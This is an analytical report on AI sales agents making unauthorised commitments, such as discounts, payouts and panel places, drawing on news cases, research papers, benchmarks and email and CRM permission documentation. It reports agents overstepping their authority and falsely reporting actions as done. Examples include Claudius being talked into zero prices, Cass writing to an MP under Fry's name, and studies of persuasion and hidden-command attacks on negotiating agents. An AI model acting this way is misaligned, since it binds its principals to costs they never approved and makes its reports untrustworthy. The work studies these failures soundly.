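| Battery maker | Tuesday: "I'm holding the last place on the Thursday panel for you until Friday." | Asks its chief engineer whether he is free | That nobody else will get the place before Friday |
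| Software supplier | Wednesday: "The last place on the Thursday panel is yours once our programme team approves." | Sends a photograph and a short biography | That the team will consider its speaker, and that a yes will mean a place |

The logistics firm has the strongest expectation, because it said what it wanted, received a plain answer and spent money as a result. The battery maker hasn't accepted yet, so it can expect a place only if it says yes by Friday. But the agent had already promised that place to the logistics firm when it offered to hold it for the battery maker. The software supplier has the least reason to book a flight, because it knows that other people have to approve its speaker. Even so, it was told by email that one place was open, and it would feel misled to learn that two other companies had been told the same.

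None of the three could have discovered the problem, because each saw only its own thread. An employee who checked the emails one at a time could easily miss it too, because each message is friendly, grammatical and plausible. An employee who didn't know that panel places were off limits would probably approve all three. To see the conflict, someone would have to read the threads together or keep a list of places with a name beside each.

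If the agent had instead promised each sponsor 20 per cent off, the company could have honoured all three discounts at a total cost of $12,000. It can give a panel place to at most one of them unless it adds more places. SaaStr's panels have two to four people and last 40 minutes, so four speakers get ten minutes each, while six would get less than seven. The three panellists who already had places would lose time because of a promise made to somebody else, and the audience would get a worse session.

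Signed terms can change what the logistics firm can reasonably expect. The terms that SaaStr's sponsors accept replace all earlier written and spoken communications on the subject. They also let SaaStr substitute another benefit for one it can't deliver, and rule out refunds unless SaaStr agrees to one in writing. If the logistics firm had signed terms like these, with an order form that did not mention the panel, it would have much less reason to count on the place, even though it signed to get the place. A public rule like SaaStr's, that sponsors never get speaking slots, would weaken all three expectations, at least for a sponsor that had read it, but few people look up the organiser's editorial policy before answering an email. A sponsor that cares mainly about the panel would do better to ask for the place on the order form, because someone at the scanner company would then have to sign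 for it and might ask the events team whether it is available.

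## Discounts and prices offered without approval

Three of the clearer reports of AI agents getting a price wrong involve companies that sell to consumers. A customer talked a small British shop's chatbot into a huge discount, a Toronto car dealer's agent mistook one number for another, and an American home warranty company's chatbot agreed to a payment that the company then refused to make. Evidence from business-to-business selling is more limited, and much of it comes from companies that sell or promote sales agents.

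### Eighty per cent off after an hour's persuasion

A British shop used a chatbot to answer basic questions outside working hours, according to KOCPC, a Taiwanese website. One customer talked to it for about an hour, first testing its arithmetic and praising the answers, then asking about discounts on an imaginary order. The chatbot offered 25 per cent off, then raised the offer to 80 per cent and wrote a coupon code.

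The checkout rejected the code, which did not exist in the shop's system. According to Hinojosa, the customer then paid a deposit on the order and typed the code into the comments. The order was for more than £8,000. If that was the full price, 80 per cent off would have left the shop with about £1,600. The owner refunded the deposit, cancelled the order and explained that the code was not valid.

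The checkout's fixed rule worked, but the customer bypassed it by writing the claim in a comment box, which accepts any text. The owner still had to notice the claim and refuse it. A business buyer could do something similar by copying a price from an AI agent's email onto a purchase order.

Both accounts come from a single post on a Reddit legal advice forum, dated 6 February 2026, and neither includes the customer's side. The story is told by the owner, who wanted to get out of the order and so had a reason to make the customer sound devious. The sequence of events is plausible, but the case is too weakly documented to support much on its own.

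Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* mentions a more extreme example, in which a user tricked a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot into agreeing to sell a Tahoe, a large SUV, for one dollar. Nobody could reasonably expect the dealer to honour that price. Prices that customers extract in this way tend to be absurd, which makes them easier to spot and refuse.

### A loan balance offered as a price

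Zack Giacomelli, by contrast, got a believable offer without using any tricks. Facing an expensive repair in 2026, he asked BMW Toronto to buy back the 2021 BMW X3 it had sold him. "Quinn from BMW Toronto" texted him, asked about the car and offered C$27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on his loan.

Giacomelli asked for more: C$28,500 according to Jalopnik, or C$28,000 according to The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot*. Quinn replied that the figure sounded reasonable and that "the team" would consider it, then proposed an appointment: "Let's lock in today at 3:30." Soon afterwards a salesperson phoned to withdraw the offer, explaining that Quinn was an AI chatbot and had made a mistake, and that the dealer would pay about C$20,000. Quinn had never identified itself as AI, according to Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price*.

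The dealer reinstated the original offer after CBC News contacted it, and Giacomelli accepted. Because of the mistake, the dealer paid roughly C$7,000, or 36 per cent, more than it had meant to. Edelstein (2026) reports in *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* that sales manager Scott Shadbolt told CBC an employee had miscommunicated and the chatbot had mistaken the loan balance for the amount the dealer was willing to pay. Shadbolt also said that Quinn's job was to pass on employees' offers, not to negotiate.

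That explanation leaves open whether Quinn's first offer was unauthorised. If an employee entered the loan balance instead of the buy-back price, Quinn did its job by passing on the figure it received. If the employee labelled the balance correctly and the model confused the two, the dealer had not authorised the offer. Either way, Quinn went beyond passing on offers when it called the higher figure reasonable.

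This is the best documented of the three cases. Giacomelli showed CBC the text messages, and the dealer's manager confirmed the error. The motoring sites all draw on CBC's report, so they don't independently confirm it.

### A payout the company disowned

In Draper, Utah, Robert Brown's air conditioner broke down while he was covered by Choice Home Warranty. A technician got it running but warned him that it would fail again, so Brown used the company's online chat to ask for a replacement. KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise* reports that he turned down a first offer, which would have cost him $1,800, and asked for the maximum payout of $3,000 to buy a unit himself.

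The reply was "We will proceed with the payout option of $3,000.00". Brown later received messages that the payment was under way, but no money came. When he phoned, an employee told him the company had been using the AI for about a week and that it was confusing people. The company refused to pay. KSL, a Utah broadcaster, then asked the company about the case. The company never answered KSL, but it told Brown it would honour the promise, and he received a cheque.

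Here the customer named the amount and the chatbot accepted it. A filter that checks only the prices an agent proposes could miss a reply of "yes, as you requested". The later messages may also have been false reports of an action, if nobody had started the payment.

Choice Home Warranty may have allowed the chatbot to make this promise. Brown says his contract lets the company repair the unit, replace it or pay him instead, so a $3,000 payout could have been an ordinary settlement. KSL does not report what the chatbot had permission to approve, and the only explanation of what went wrong is Brown's recollection of an employee's remark. A company that regrets a valid promise can blame a faulty chatbot. Katie Hass, who directs Utah's consumer protection division, told KSL that companies used to make the same excuse about rogue salespeople.

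The dealer and the warranty company both paid after a reporter called, whereas Air Canada paid only after losing a tribunal case over its chatbot's advice on bereavement fares. These outcomes are a poor guide to what usually happens, because reporters hear from customers whom a company has refused and rarely hear about mistaken prices that the company honoured or the customer did not pursue.

### What changes when the buyer is a company

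A mistake like Quinn's could easily happen in business selling. A buyer's CRM record may contain the list price, last year's price, the buyer's budget and an expired quote. If an AI agent sends the buyer the wrong figure, it has made a credible offer. If that figure is the budget, the buyer may think the seller has agreed to it.

A business buyer is also less likely to recognise the error, because many business products have no published price and buyers expect to negotiate. A company offered 35 per cent off may think it has bargained well, whereas anyone can see that 80 per cent off a shop's published price is odd. The company would then have better reason to rely on the offer than the British shopper did.

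On the other hand, an emailed price is rarely the last step in a sale. Quoting software with a minimum price would block a 35 per cent discount, much as the British shop's checkout rejected the coupon, so the seller would find the mistake before anyone signed an order or paid. But the buyer may already have budgeted for the lower price and turned down a competitor, in which case the seller has to accept a bad deal or anger the customer.

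Professional buyers press for lower prices as part of their job. Experiments summarised in *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) suggest that such pressure could work on AI agents. In one, a customer-service agent granted an exception that its policy forbade after a self-interested user argued for it. In another, an agent judging sales leads accepted a sales representative's claim in nearly every case where the company's records contradicted it. Neither experiment tested a buyer haggling over a contract. The same paper also notes that the newest models yield less to users' wishes, so an agent running on one may be harder to talk into a lower price than the British shop's chatbot.

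According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), business-to-business negotiation systems such as Pactum and Arkestro give their agents contract terms, permitted ranges and rules to fall back on. An AI SDR whose instructions cover only meetings may have no such range, so when a buyer asks whether $60,000 would be acceptable, it has nothing to compare the number with.

Chatbots on business software sites have strayed off topic. *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild*, by McLaughlin and Holmes in The Information, describes a test of chatbots at Glean, which sells AI search, and AutoRabit, which helps developers manage code. Glean's chatbot recommended two to three bottles of vodka for a party of about 20, and AutoRabit's gave advice on taking magic mushrooms. The article reports no improper discount from either. A company is likely to have written rules about prices but not about topics like these,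 so the answers are weak evidence of how the chatbots would respond to a buyer who asked for 30 per cent off.

### Counting unauthorised offers in a field trial

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) provides a better measure. It reports a trial on 100 live websites from May to September 2026. Some visitors got Javo, a sales agent that Tannenbaum's company sells, and others got an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Both agents had the same tools and a written instruction that listed the site's permitted offers and forbade all others. A filter also checked prices and discounts against the site's data before the visitor saw them.

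Tannenbaum defines an unauthorised offer as a discount, bundle, upgrade or term that is not on the site's list, and gives the example "I can do 15% off if you order now". Auditors checked a random sample of 2,000 conversations from each agent, plus any that monitoring software or a complaint had flagged, without knowing which agent they were reading. They found three unauthorised offers from GPT-5.2 and none from Javo.

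These numbers are reassuringly low, but they do not show that Javo is safer. If the two agents were equally likely to make such offers, all three would still come from the same agent a quarter of the time. Finding none in 2,000 random conversations is also consistent with a true rate of about one in 670. About 452,000 visitors talked to Javo, so that rate would mean nearly 700 unauthorised offers, although the monitoring software should have caught some of them.

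Unauthorised discounts also led to an agent being paused on two sites, for a total of five days. The threshold for a pause was 0.1 per cent of a site's conversations, measured weekly. An average site had about 200 conversations a week with each agent, so a single bad offer could have been enough. Tannenbaum does not say which agent caused the pauses. If it was Javo, they are hard to reconcile with a count of zero.

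The trial covers little business-to-business selling. Only three of the 100 sites belonged to business logistics companies, and the trial measured success there by the number of qualified leads, not by negotiated prices. Tannenbaum runs the company behind Javo and reports no independent statistical review. The auditors also read 1,000 conversations with human sales staff, but the paper does not report how many unauthorised offers those staff made.

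### Scheduled discounts and panicking salespeople

SaaStr argues that Amelia AI, the agent on its event website, is better than people at discounting. The agent gives a set discount on a set schedule. SaaStr finds that buyers like discounts, so it raises its prices by 20 per cent and then takes 20 per cent off. A $100 item is repriced at $120 and sells for $96.

According to SaaStr's *Top 10 Takeaways from The Agents 006*, salespeople are less consistent, raising discounts from 20 to 34 per cent when a deal looks shaky. By its estimate, this costs $1,400 on a $10,000 ticket. SaaStr adds that the bigger discount does not close more deals, but publishes no data to support this.

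The amounts grow with the deal. Suppose a conference sells a sponsorship package with a list price of $85,000, and that it would win 33 of every 100 prospects by offering 20 per cent off:

| Discount | Price paid | Less than at 20 per cent off | Sales per 100 prospects needed for the same revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | $68,000 | $0 | 33 |
| 25 per cent | $63,750 | $4,250 | about 35 |
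| 30 per cent | $59,500 | $8,500 | about 38 |
| 34 per cent | $56,100 | $11,900 | 40 |

A representative who offers a 34 per cent discount gives up $11,900 on each sale. The deeper discount pays for itself only if it wins seven more prospects in every hundred, or more than that if each sponsor also costs money to serve. If SaaStr is right that it wins no more, the $11,900 is wasted. If the discount saves enough uncertain deals, the representative may have judged well, and an agent that never offers more than 20 per cent would lose those sales.

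SaaStr's evidence for steady automated discounts comes from ticket sales. Salesforce reports that SaaStr's agent, Amelia AI, must never quote exact pricing, and its discount codes go to people buying tickets. People still negotiate the sponsorships, so SaaStr's experience does not show whether automated discounts would stay steady on large deals.

SaaStr's comparison with staff is also uneven. It likens Amelia AI's discounting to quoting software, but sales representatives who had to use the same software could not give a 34 per cent discount either. SaaStr is comparing an agent that has a discount limit with people who apparently have none, so the difference may be due more to the limit than to the agent.

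An AI agent can also be consistently wrong. A representative who panics loses $11,900 on one package, but if someone enters 34 per cent as the standard discount, an agent will offer it to every buyer until somebody notices. The seller would lose $119,000 on ten packages. One error spread widely at SaaStr, where a marketing agent emailed 1,500 people from an address that its written rules had banned for years.

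Still, the public record probably makes human salespeople look better than they are. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026) criticises BMW Toronto for letting a chatbot make a firm offer without a person checking it, but also reminds dealers how often their own staff overpay for used cars. People don't report those purchases to CBC News. A salesperson's 34 per cent discount is just as unlikely to make the news, and it would not count as unauthorised if a manager approved it.

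## Why a language model promises what it was not allowed to promise

A language model writes a reply one small piece at a time, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. For a sales agent, that text includes the company's instructions, any records the software has retrieved and the buyer's messages. Nothing in this process checks whether the company allows a particular promise. An instruction such as "never offer discounts" makes the model less likely to offer one, but the rest of the text or the model's training can outweigh the instruction.

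A language model may make an unauthorised promise because it lacks a fact and supplies a likely one, because its goal or training favours a sale, because a customer pushes for it, or because it does not read or apply a rule. These causes overlap, and a single email rarely shows which one led to the promise. Experiments can separate them better, though most measure something slightly different from promises to business buyers.

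### Filling a gap with a plausible answer

Lindsay, the SaaStr conference agent that invented scheduling availability in testing, worked from articles about the sessions and attendees' CRM records, according to Salesforce. Neither source would normally show when someone was free. But event assistants usually answer questions about availability with a time, so a model that has learned from such exchanges can offer a time without any information about who is free.

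The fix was an instruction to admit uncertainty. That is consistent with this explanation, because it suggests that the model could already write an honest answer and only needed to be told to. Salesforce publishes neither the test questions nor the number of wrong answers, so the case doesn't show how often this happens.

In Tannenbaum's trial on 100 websites, auditors found product or policy claims that the site's data did not support in 0.56 per cent of the GPT-5.2 agent's messages and 0.15 per cent of Javo's, although both agents could look up the catalogue and the policies. A typical GPT-5.2 conversation had six messages. If the agent wrote half of them, about one conversation in 60 contained an unsupported claim, roughly ten times the rate of unauthorised offers in the same audit. A filter removed some bad offers before visitors saw them, which may explain part of the gap. Many of the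 unsupported claims probably described products without promising anything.

A missing fact cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also break rules that are in front of them.

### Pursuing a sales target

An AI SDR usually has instructions to book meetings, and a generous promise makes a meeting more likely. A developer can also train the model to pursue that goal. Tannenbaum trained Javo on 190,000 pairs of sales messages, each pair taken from similar points in real conversations. The training favoured the message that came before progress, such as a booking, over the one that came before the customer stalled or left. A message offering an unapproved discount could easily be the favoured one in its pair.

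Tannenbaum also trained Javo on 34,000 examples of respecting limits, including the rule against discounts outside the site's policy, and tested a version without them. That version sold slightly better to simulated customers, scoring 7.13 out of 10 against 7.01 for the full version. But on a test of handling shop customers within store policy, it scored 58 per cent, against 73 for the full version and 65 for the model before any sales training. Sales training alone seems to have made the model worse at following policy, and the extra examples seem to have reversed this. However, this is a single comparison by the company that sells Javo, and a model can also score low on that test by failing to finish tasks.

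*R2A-Sales* (Qin and Zhao, 2026) tested AI sales agents in simulated conversations in Chinese about business software, household energy and vocational training. A supplementary run replaced the sales goal with neutral assistance and kept the same 912 scenarios, tools and small model, Qwen3-8B. The share of conversations with a serious rule violation fell from 67.8 to 53.6 per cent. The sales goal therefore increased serious violations by this model, but more than half of the conversations still contained one without it.

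In *Sell More, Play Less*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 15 models sell consumer goods and financial products to simulated customers in 1,805 scenarios. They noticed that the agents occasionally offered discounts that were not in their product scripts, despite explicit instructions to keep to the guidelines. They give no count, and they attribute the discounts to the pursuit of sales without testing that explanation. Their scoring would also reward the behaviour, because half the score measures how willing to buy the customer seems and half measures how skilfully the agent advanced the sale, with no deduction for offers the seller never approved.

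The most dramatic example is weaker evidence. Mathematician Hannah Fry and software engineer Brendan Maginnis built an agent named Cass, which designed a mug and opened an online shop to sell it. They then told Cass they would switch it off and erase its memory unless it made a sale by 9 a.m. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) reports that Cass wrote to a newspaper's technology editor, pitched to the Science Museum in London and sent many other messages and posts, but sold nothing. Fry and Maginnis had given Cass broad freedom to act, so the messages may not have exceeded its permission, and the article describes no comparison run without the deadline.

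### Giving way to a customer

Developers train general-purpose models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. An AI sales agent also receives its employer's rules and the customer's demands as text in the same input, so a firmly worded demand can affect the reply much as an instruction would.

Persistence makes this worse even if the agent refuses almost every request. If an agent gives in to one request in 50, and each attempt is independent, a buyer who asks 30 times has about a 45 per cent chance of getting at least one yes. One is all the buyer needs, and the buyer can then quote it back.

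PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how Anthropic and Andon Labs tested this, partly by accident, with a small shop managed by Claudius, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude. At Anthropic's office, Claudius made up business details and promised to appear in person the next day in a blazer and a red tie, which software cannot do. The shop then moved to The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where nearly 70 journalists dealt with Claudius over a group chat. They twice persuaded it to cut every price to zero, once by appealing to its supposed "communist roots" and once with fabricated minutes of a board meeting. Claudius also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, gave them all away, and finished more than $1,000 in the red.

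The journalists were trying to break the shop, and few buyers would put in that much effort for a discount on scanners. The appeal to communism relied on persuasion, but the fake minutes gave Claudius false information about what its own company had decided, which might have fooled a human shop assistant too.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) reports similar failures with newer models. Over two weeks in February 2026, 20 researchers tested agents that had email accounts, lasting memory and control of their own computers. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners and disclosed sensitive information. One reset its email account at an outsider's request and lost access to its mail. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the computer showed that it had not. The researchers were looking for weaknesses and did not measure how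 often they occur. They also let untrusted people talk to the agents, against the software's advice. A company with a sales agent can hardly follow that advice, since the agent has to talk to prospects, who are all outsiders.

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) reports a controlled test in which 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, negotiated refunds, bills and private sales for a simulated person. The person set one threshold for deals the agent could accept alone and a lower one for deals it had to ask about first, much like a tiered discount policy. Each model went through 1,435 negotiations, and between 2 and 23 per cent of them, depending on the model, included an authority breach, meaning that the agent accepted a deal or shared a protected document without the approval it needed.

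Liu repeated each situation while varying the opponent's behaviour. Compared with a cooperative opponent, very low opening offers raised the share of negotiations with a breach of duty by 6 percentage points. False urgency and invented legal or policy limits made no measurable difference. Hiding commands to the agent in the opponent's message had the largest effect, at 16 points. The invented limits may have failed where the journalists' minutes succeeded because the limits described the opponent's rules, while the minutes were presented as coming from the agent's own side.

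However, ordinary work pressure can lead agents to exceed their authorisation more often than malicious commands do. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four recent models on 87 pairs of tasks. One version of each task contained a malicious command, and the other contained a benign pressure of the kind that agents meet in normal work. The agents exceeded their authorisation in 17.6 per cent of runs with the malicious command and 23.5 per cent of runs with the benign pressure. Developers have worked hard to make models resist hidden commands, which may explain why this result differs from Liu's, since Liu tested smaller models with their step-by-step reasoning switched off or set low.

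A customer can also ask for a weaker commitment than the forbidden one. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) includes a test in which a software salesperson offers 20 per cent off to anyone who commits tonight. The buyer's agent must refuse to sign, and must also refuse a "signed intent" or a "soft pre-commit". Similarly, a seller's agent might refuse a request for 30 per cent off, then write that something close to 30 should be possible if the buyer signs this week.

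But an agent can make an unauthorised promise without pressure from a customer. Su and colleagues describe agents that invented discounts to win the sale, and do not mention persistent pressure from customers.

### Leaving a rule unread or unapplied

SaaStr's *The Agents #006* (2026) describes how the company's marketing agent, 10K, sent an email from a prohibited address. Shortly before going on stage at their own conference, SaaStr's staff realised they had not reminded founders and investors about a brunch. Another agent, Annie, declined the job because it could find only 17 suitable people, although it had access to all the data. 10K went through 10,000 records in minutes, corrected a mix-up between a software company and an investment firm with a similar name, sent a sample and asked for approval. It then emailed more than 1,000 people from the prohibited address, although the rule against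 using that address was stored in its memory.

When asked for an explanation, 10K replied that it had forgotten to read its memory and should have referred an irreversible action to another model for review. This explanation is plausible, but it is weak evidence, because a model describes its own mistakes as it writes anything else, by producing likely text. A log of the files the software opened would show whether the rule reached the model, but SaaStr's post does not mention one. SaaStr blames its own haste as well, and says that agents cut corners when they pursue a goal. Someone also seems to have approved the email without noticing the address.

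The brunch was real and SaaStr wanted people to come, so the email broke a rule without making an unauthorised commitment. An agent could overlook a rule against discounts in the same way.

In Qin and Zhao's main experiment, the models were given the text of every rule they were tested on, so not having seen the rule can't explain their failures. The experiment tested each rule twice. The first test asked the model to apply the rule to a single customer request. The second required it to follow the rule through a sales conversation of up to six turns, with tools for sending material, quoting prices and registering leads. Eight models complied in 90 to 99 per cent of the single requests, but got through only 3 to 17 per cent of the conversations safely.

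For example, GPT-5 mini correctly distinguished a confirmed tuition price from unverified future fees. In the matching conversation, the customer ended the discussion and asked the agent to stop selling, but the agent again offered to check the list of fees.

These results exaggerate the danger for an ordinary sales agent. Every scenario in the main results involved something that the rules forbade or restricted. The eight models were mostly small or cheap versions, and none was a flagship model from the leading American companies. Another language model identified most of the violations, and Qin and Zhao publish no check of its accuracy against human judges. The most common failure was continuing to sell after the customer had set a boundary, which is unpleasant but does not commit the seller to anything. However, conversations that ran out of turns were not the main cause of the low scores,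 since only 5 per cent ended that way without a violation.

Among the conversations that ended in an unsafe failure, 73 per cent first went wrong on the third or fourth turn. By then the model has to keep track of the customer's wishes, its own goal and its tools as well as the rule. A company that checks only an agent's opening emails would miss most failures of this kind.

A model may also keep following a rule after it has changed. In 30 per cent of Liu's situations, the simulated person raised the minimum acceptable value partway through the negotiation. Of the agreements reached afterwards, 13 per cent met the old limit but not the new one. Similarly, a sales agent that has offered a spring discount in four messages could offer it in a fifth after learning that the discount has ended.

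### What the standard tests count

*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), by Salesforce researchers, is one of the few tests that include business-to-business sales work. It uses two copies of Salesforce's CRM filled with invented data, one for a company that sells to businesses and one for a company that sells to consumers. Most of its 4,280 queries cover 19 tasks in sales, customer service and quoting. The best agents completed about 58 per cent of tasks when they received all the information at once, and about 35 per cent when they had to ask a simulated user for it over several messages.

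Those scores are from May 2025, and the models are now outdated. By October 2026, three of the four models in Zhang and colleagues' tests completed about 95 per cent of their tasks. The tasks were different and fairly short, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but 35 per cent is no longer a reliable description of current agents.

CRMArena-Pro also measures a limited form of "policy compliance", through tasks such as checking whether a quote contains an invalid combination of products or whether a lead meets the company's criteria. An agent could be very good at finding a forbidden discount in somebody else's quote and still offer one itself, as Qin and Zhao's results suggest. The confidentiality test is more relevant to unauthorised commitments, because the right response is to refuse. In some queries, the user asks for unpublished pricing strategies. The 2025 models almost never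 refused unless the researchers added a specific instruction, and that instruction often made them worse at their other tasks.

The tau-bench family comes closer to a live conversation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the original version, in which a simulated customer with a goal, such as changing a flight, talks to an agent that has a database and a set of policy rules. Its successor, tau2-bench, covers airlines, shops and telecoms. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), the agent must act correctly in some tasks and refuse in others, and the test checks both the final state of the database and statements about what should have happened. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) notes that the newer tau3-bench has an updated airline policy, so scores from different versions are not directly comparable.

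On the original retail tasks, the best general-purpose model in Tannenbaum's 2026 comparison scored 73 per cent, the same as Javo. The failures include both broken rules and unfinished jobs, and only the broken rules resemble an unauthorised promise. The original test also relies heavily on the database, and Qin and Zhao point out that an agent can reach the correct final state by a route that violates the policy. For example, if an agent correctly exchanges a pair of shoes but adds that the next pair will be half price, the database will still be correct.

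The benchmark family also scores repeated attempts, because a company needs an agent that gets the same task right every time. A model that succeeds on 90 per cent of single attempts would succeed four times in a row on only 66 per cent of tasks if the attempts were independent. In practice, the figure is usually higher because a model tends to fail the same hard tasks repeatedly. A company whose customers keep asking the same hard question may therefore still see frequent failures.

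### What 99 per cent compliance means

An average score can sound much safer than it is. If an agent follows the rules in 99 per cent of conversations, then 1,000 conversations will contain about ten breaches. SaaStr's website agent handled about 402,000 conversations for one conference:

| Conversations without a breach | Expected breaches in 1,000 | Chance of at least one in 1,000 | Expected breaches in 402,000 |
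|---|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 10 | over 99.9 per cent | about 4,000 |
| 99.9 per cent | 1 | 63 per cent | about 400 |
| 99.99 per cent | 0.1 | 10 per cent | about 40 |

The compliance rate has to come from ordinary conversations, though, and most tests deliberately use difficult ones. Zhang and colleagues based their 286 tasks on 44 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Across 6,864 runs, the agents exceeded their authorisation 19.2 per cent of the time. If one sales conversation in a hundred presented a comparable situation, which is only a guess, the agent would exceed its authorisation in about two conversations in a thousand. Such situations could be far rarer for an agent that answers questions about badge collection and far more common for one that discusses renewals with professional buyers.

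The table's middle column is also based on the false assumption that breaches are independent. Every copy of an agent has the same model and instructions, so a question that produces a bad answer once will probably produce it again, whereas ten salespeople would make different mistakes. A company might see nothing wrong for months, then receive 50 identical complaints after a competitor cuts its prices and all the company's customers ask for a matching offer.

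A compliance score counts every breach equally, although some do much more harm than others. Ten invitations to the wrong session are a nuisance, while an exclusive partnership promised to the wrong company could take months to undo.

### Whether better models will remove the problem

There is reasonable evidence that better models make fewer of these mistakes. Tang and colleagues found false reports of completed actions in several small models and none in a much larger one. In Liu's test, authority breaches fell from 23 per cent of negotiations with the smallest Gemma 4 model to 7 per cent with the largest, and from 19 per cent with the two-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to 4 per cent with the 27-billion-parameter one. Liu tested only five or six models in each family and found no statistically significant trend with size. A decline is still what one would expect, because stronger models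 are better at keeping track of a limit over a long conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol also had the lowest rate of the four models in Zhang and colleagues' test.

However, across Zhang and colleagues' 24 combinations of model, reasoning setting and agent software, the share of tasks completed did not correlate with the share that exceeded authorisation. GLM 5.3 completed about 95 per cent of its tasks but had the highest single rate of overstepping, 26.6 per cent. More reasoning made little difference overall, with agents overstepping in 19.3 per cent of runs at low effort and 19.1 per cent at high effort. This weakens the hope that longer reasoning will keep a model within its limits, but it does not settle whether next year's models will be better. Testing that would require running the same tasks on several generations of models.

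A more capable agent might cause more breaches, because companies give it longer tasks and it makes more decisions without asking. If an older agent makes five decisions per sale and gets one in 100 wrong, it makes at least one error in about 5 per cent of sales. A newer agent that makes 50 decisions per sale and gets one in 500 wrong makes at least one error in about 10 per cent of sales, even though each decision is five times less likely to be wrong.

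Some behaviour fits this argument. When Fry's team asked Cass to report a pothole, it found the right address, filed the complaint and then wrote to Fry's member of Parliament, signing the letter with Fry's name. A less capable agent would probably have stopped at the complaint, if it had got that far. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort had to find a sales target in its own workspace. It searched elsewhere on the computer, read a private finance file and ran out of steps before finishing.

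How much an agent does unasked seems to depend on its training and instructions as well as its ability. The evidence does not establish that capable agents generally make more unrequested decisions. Shapira and colleagues were surprised to find the reverse. Their agents rarely used the functions that would have let them work alone, and kept requesting detailed instructions even after one owner had told an agent to act independently. Tannenbaum's two versions of Javo had almost the same selling skill but scored 15 points apart on store policy because of a comparatively small set of training examples.

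Better models will probably do most to reduce invented facts and forgotten rules, because the right answer is already available or the model could report that it is missing. They can help less when the company never stated a limit. No model can work out from its instructions that the events team gave away the last panel place this morning. It can only ask, which does seem to help. Zhang and colleagues' agents overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6 per cent of the others. Cautious agents may both ask more and overstep less, which would explain some of the difference, but it remained after the researchers allowed for the model, the software and the type of task.

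The models differed widely in how often they consulted the user. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 45.6 per cent of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 8.3 per cent. The simulated user answered every question immediately, no matter how many it received. If SaaStr's website agent had asked about even 1 per cent of its conversations, the company's three employees would have had about 4,000 questions to answer, many while a visitor waited in the chat window.

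## How shared customer records and email tools turn errors into commitments

SaaStr uses an AI agent to build presentations to persuade past sponsors to sign up again. SaaStr reports that the agent still sometimes makes up numbers, even though its instructions forbid this four times, in capitals. SaaStr prefers to have a person send each presentation, so that they can correct any invented numbers first. But the company also plans to send a custom proposal to everyone who books a meeting or downloads its media kit, with no person involved. An invented number would then go straight to a buyer, who might sign because of it.

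A model's output is only text until other software sends, saves or publishes it, so connecting the model to that software can turn its errors into commitments even if the model gets no worse. Someone can fix a wrong figure in a draft email in a minute, but once the email has reached another company's server, the sender can only send a correction.

Most actions by AI agents are easier to reverse. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on Claude. Only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, a category that includes emailing a customer, and 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way. Privacy rules kept Anthropic from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering and at most a few per cent were in sales, so these averages are a poor guide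 to an AI SDR, which mainly emails strangers.

Most of the evidence on how connected tools spread errors comes from suppliers' documentation and from SaaStr's accounts of its own mistakes.

### What permission to send email covers

Google's list of permissions that a program can request for a Gmail account includes "Send email on your behalf", which covers both a meeting reminder and an offer of half-price scanners. None of the listed permissions lets a program write drafts without also letting it send them. A company that wants its agent only to write drafts in Gmail therefore has to enforce that limit in other software.

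According to Microsoft's *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online*, the company's email service has separate permissions for drafting and sending, so an administrator can let an agent write emails that only a person can send. The administrator can also limit the agent to certain mailboxes. Without that limit, a program with permission to send can send as any user, including the chief executive.

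Limits on which mailboxes an agent can use are easy to get wrong in Microsoft Exchange. Exchange adds permissions together, so a narrow permission doesn't restrict an agent that still holds a broad one granted earlier in another Microsoft system. Changes also take between 30 minutes and two hours to apply. If a company's agent sends 70,000 emails a month around the clock, or about 100 an hour, it could send up to about 200 more after an administrator withdraws permission. Confining an agent to one mailbox also doesn't limit whom it can email. Microsoft explains that limiting recipients requires a separate rule on the mail server.

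Sales software adds its own limits. Apart from the choice of whether a person approves each email, the "guardrails" in HubSpot's *Set up and use the prospecting agent* control only when the agent may send emails, how long it must wait between them and how many it may send to each contact. They would not stop the agent from offering a buyer a free year. Users enter limits on content in a text box for custom instructions. A preview then shows how the agent will apply the instructions, which parts are unclear and what it can't do. This should help catch ambiguous wording, but the limits are still only written instructions.

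CRM permissions work in much the same way. Microsoft Dynamics 365 sets them by type of record and by operation, such as reading, creating or changing a lead. The same permission to change a lead lets someone correct a phone number or enter a discount that nobody approved.

Some agents have far more access than email requires. Microsoft's Sales Development agent, a preview product separate from its Sales Qualification Agent, can send mail, read all channel messages in the company's chat software, change any file its user can open and fully control the company's shared document sites. Some of this access is useful for finding product documents, but the same access would technically let the agent edit the price list it quotes from.

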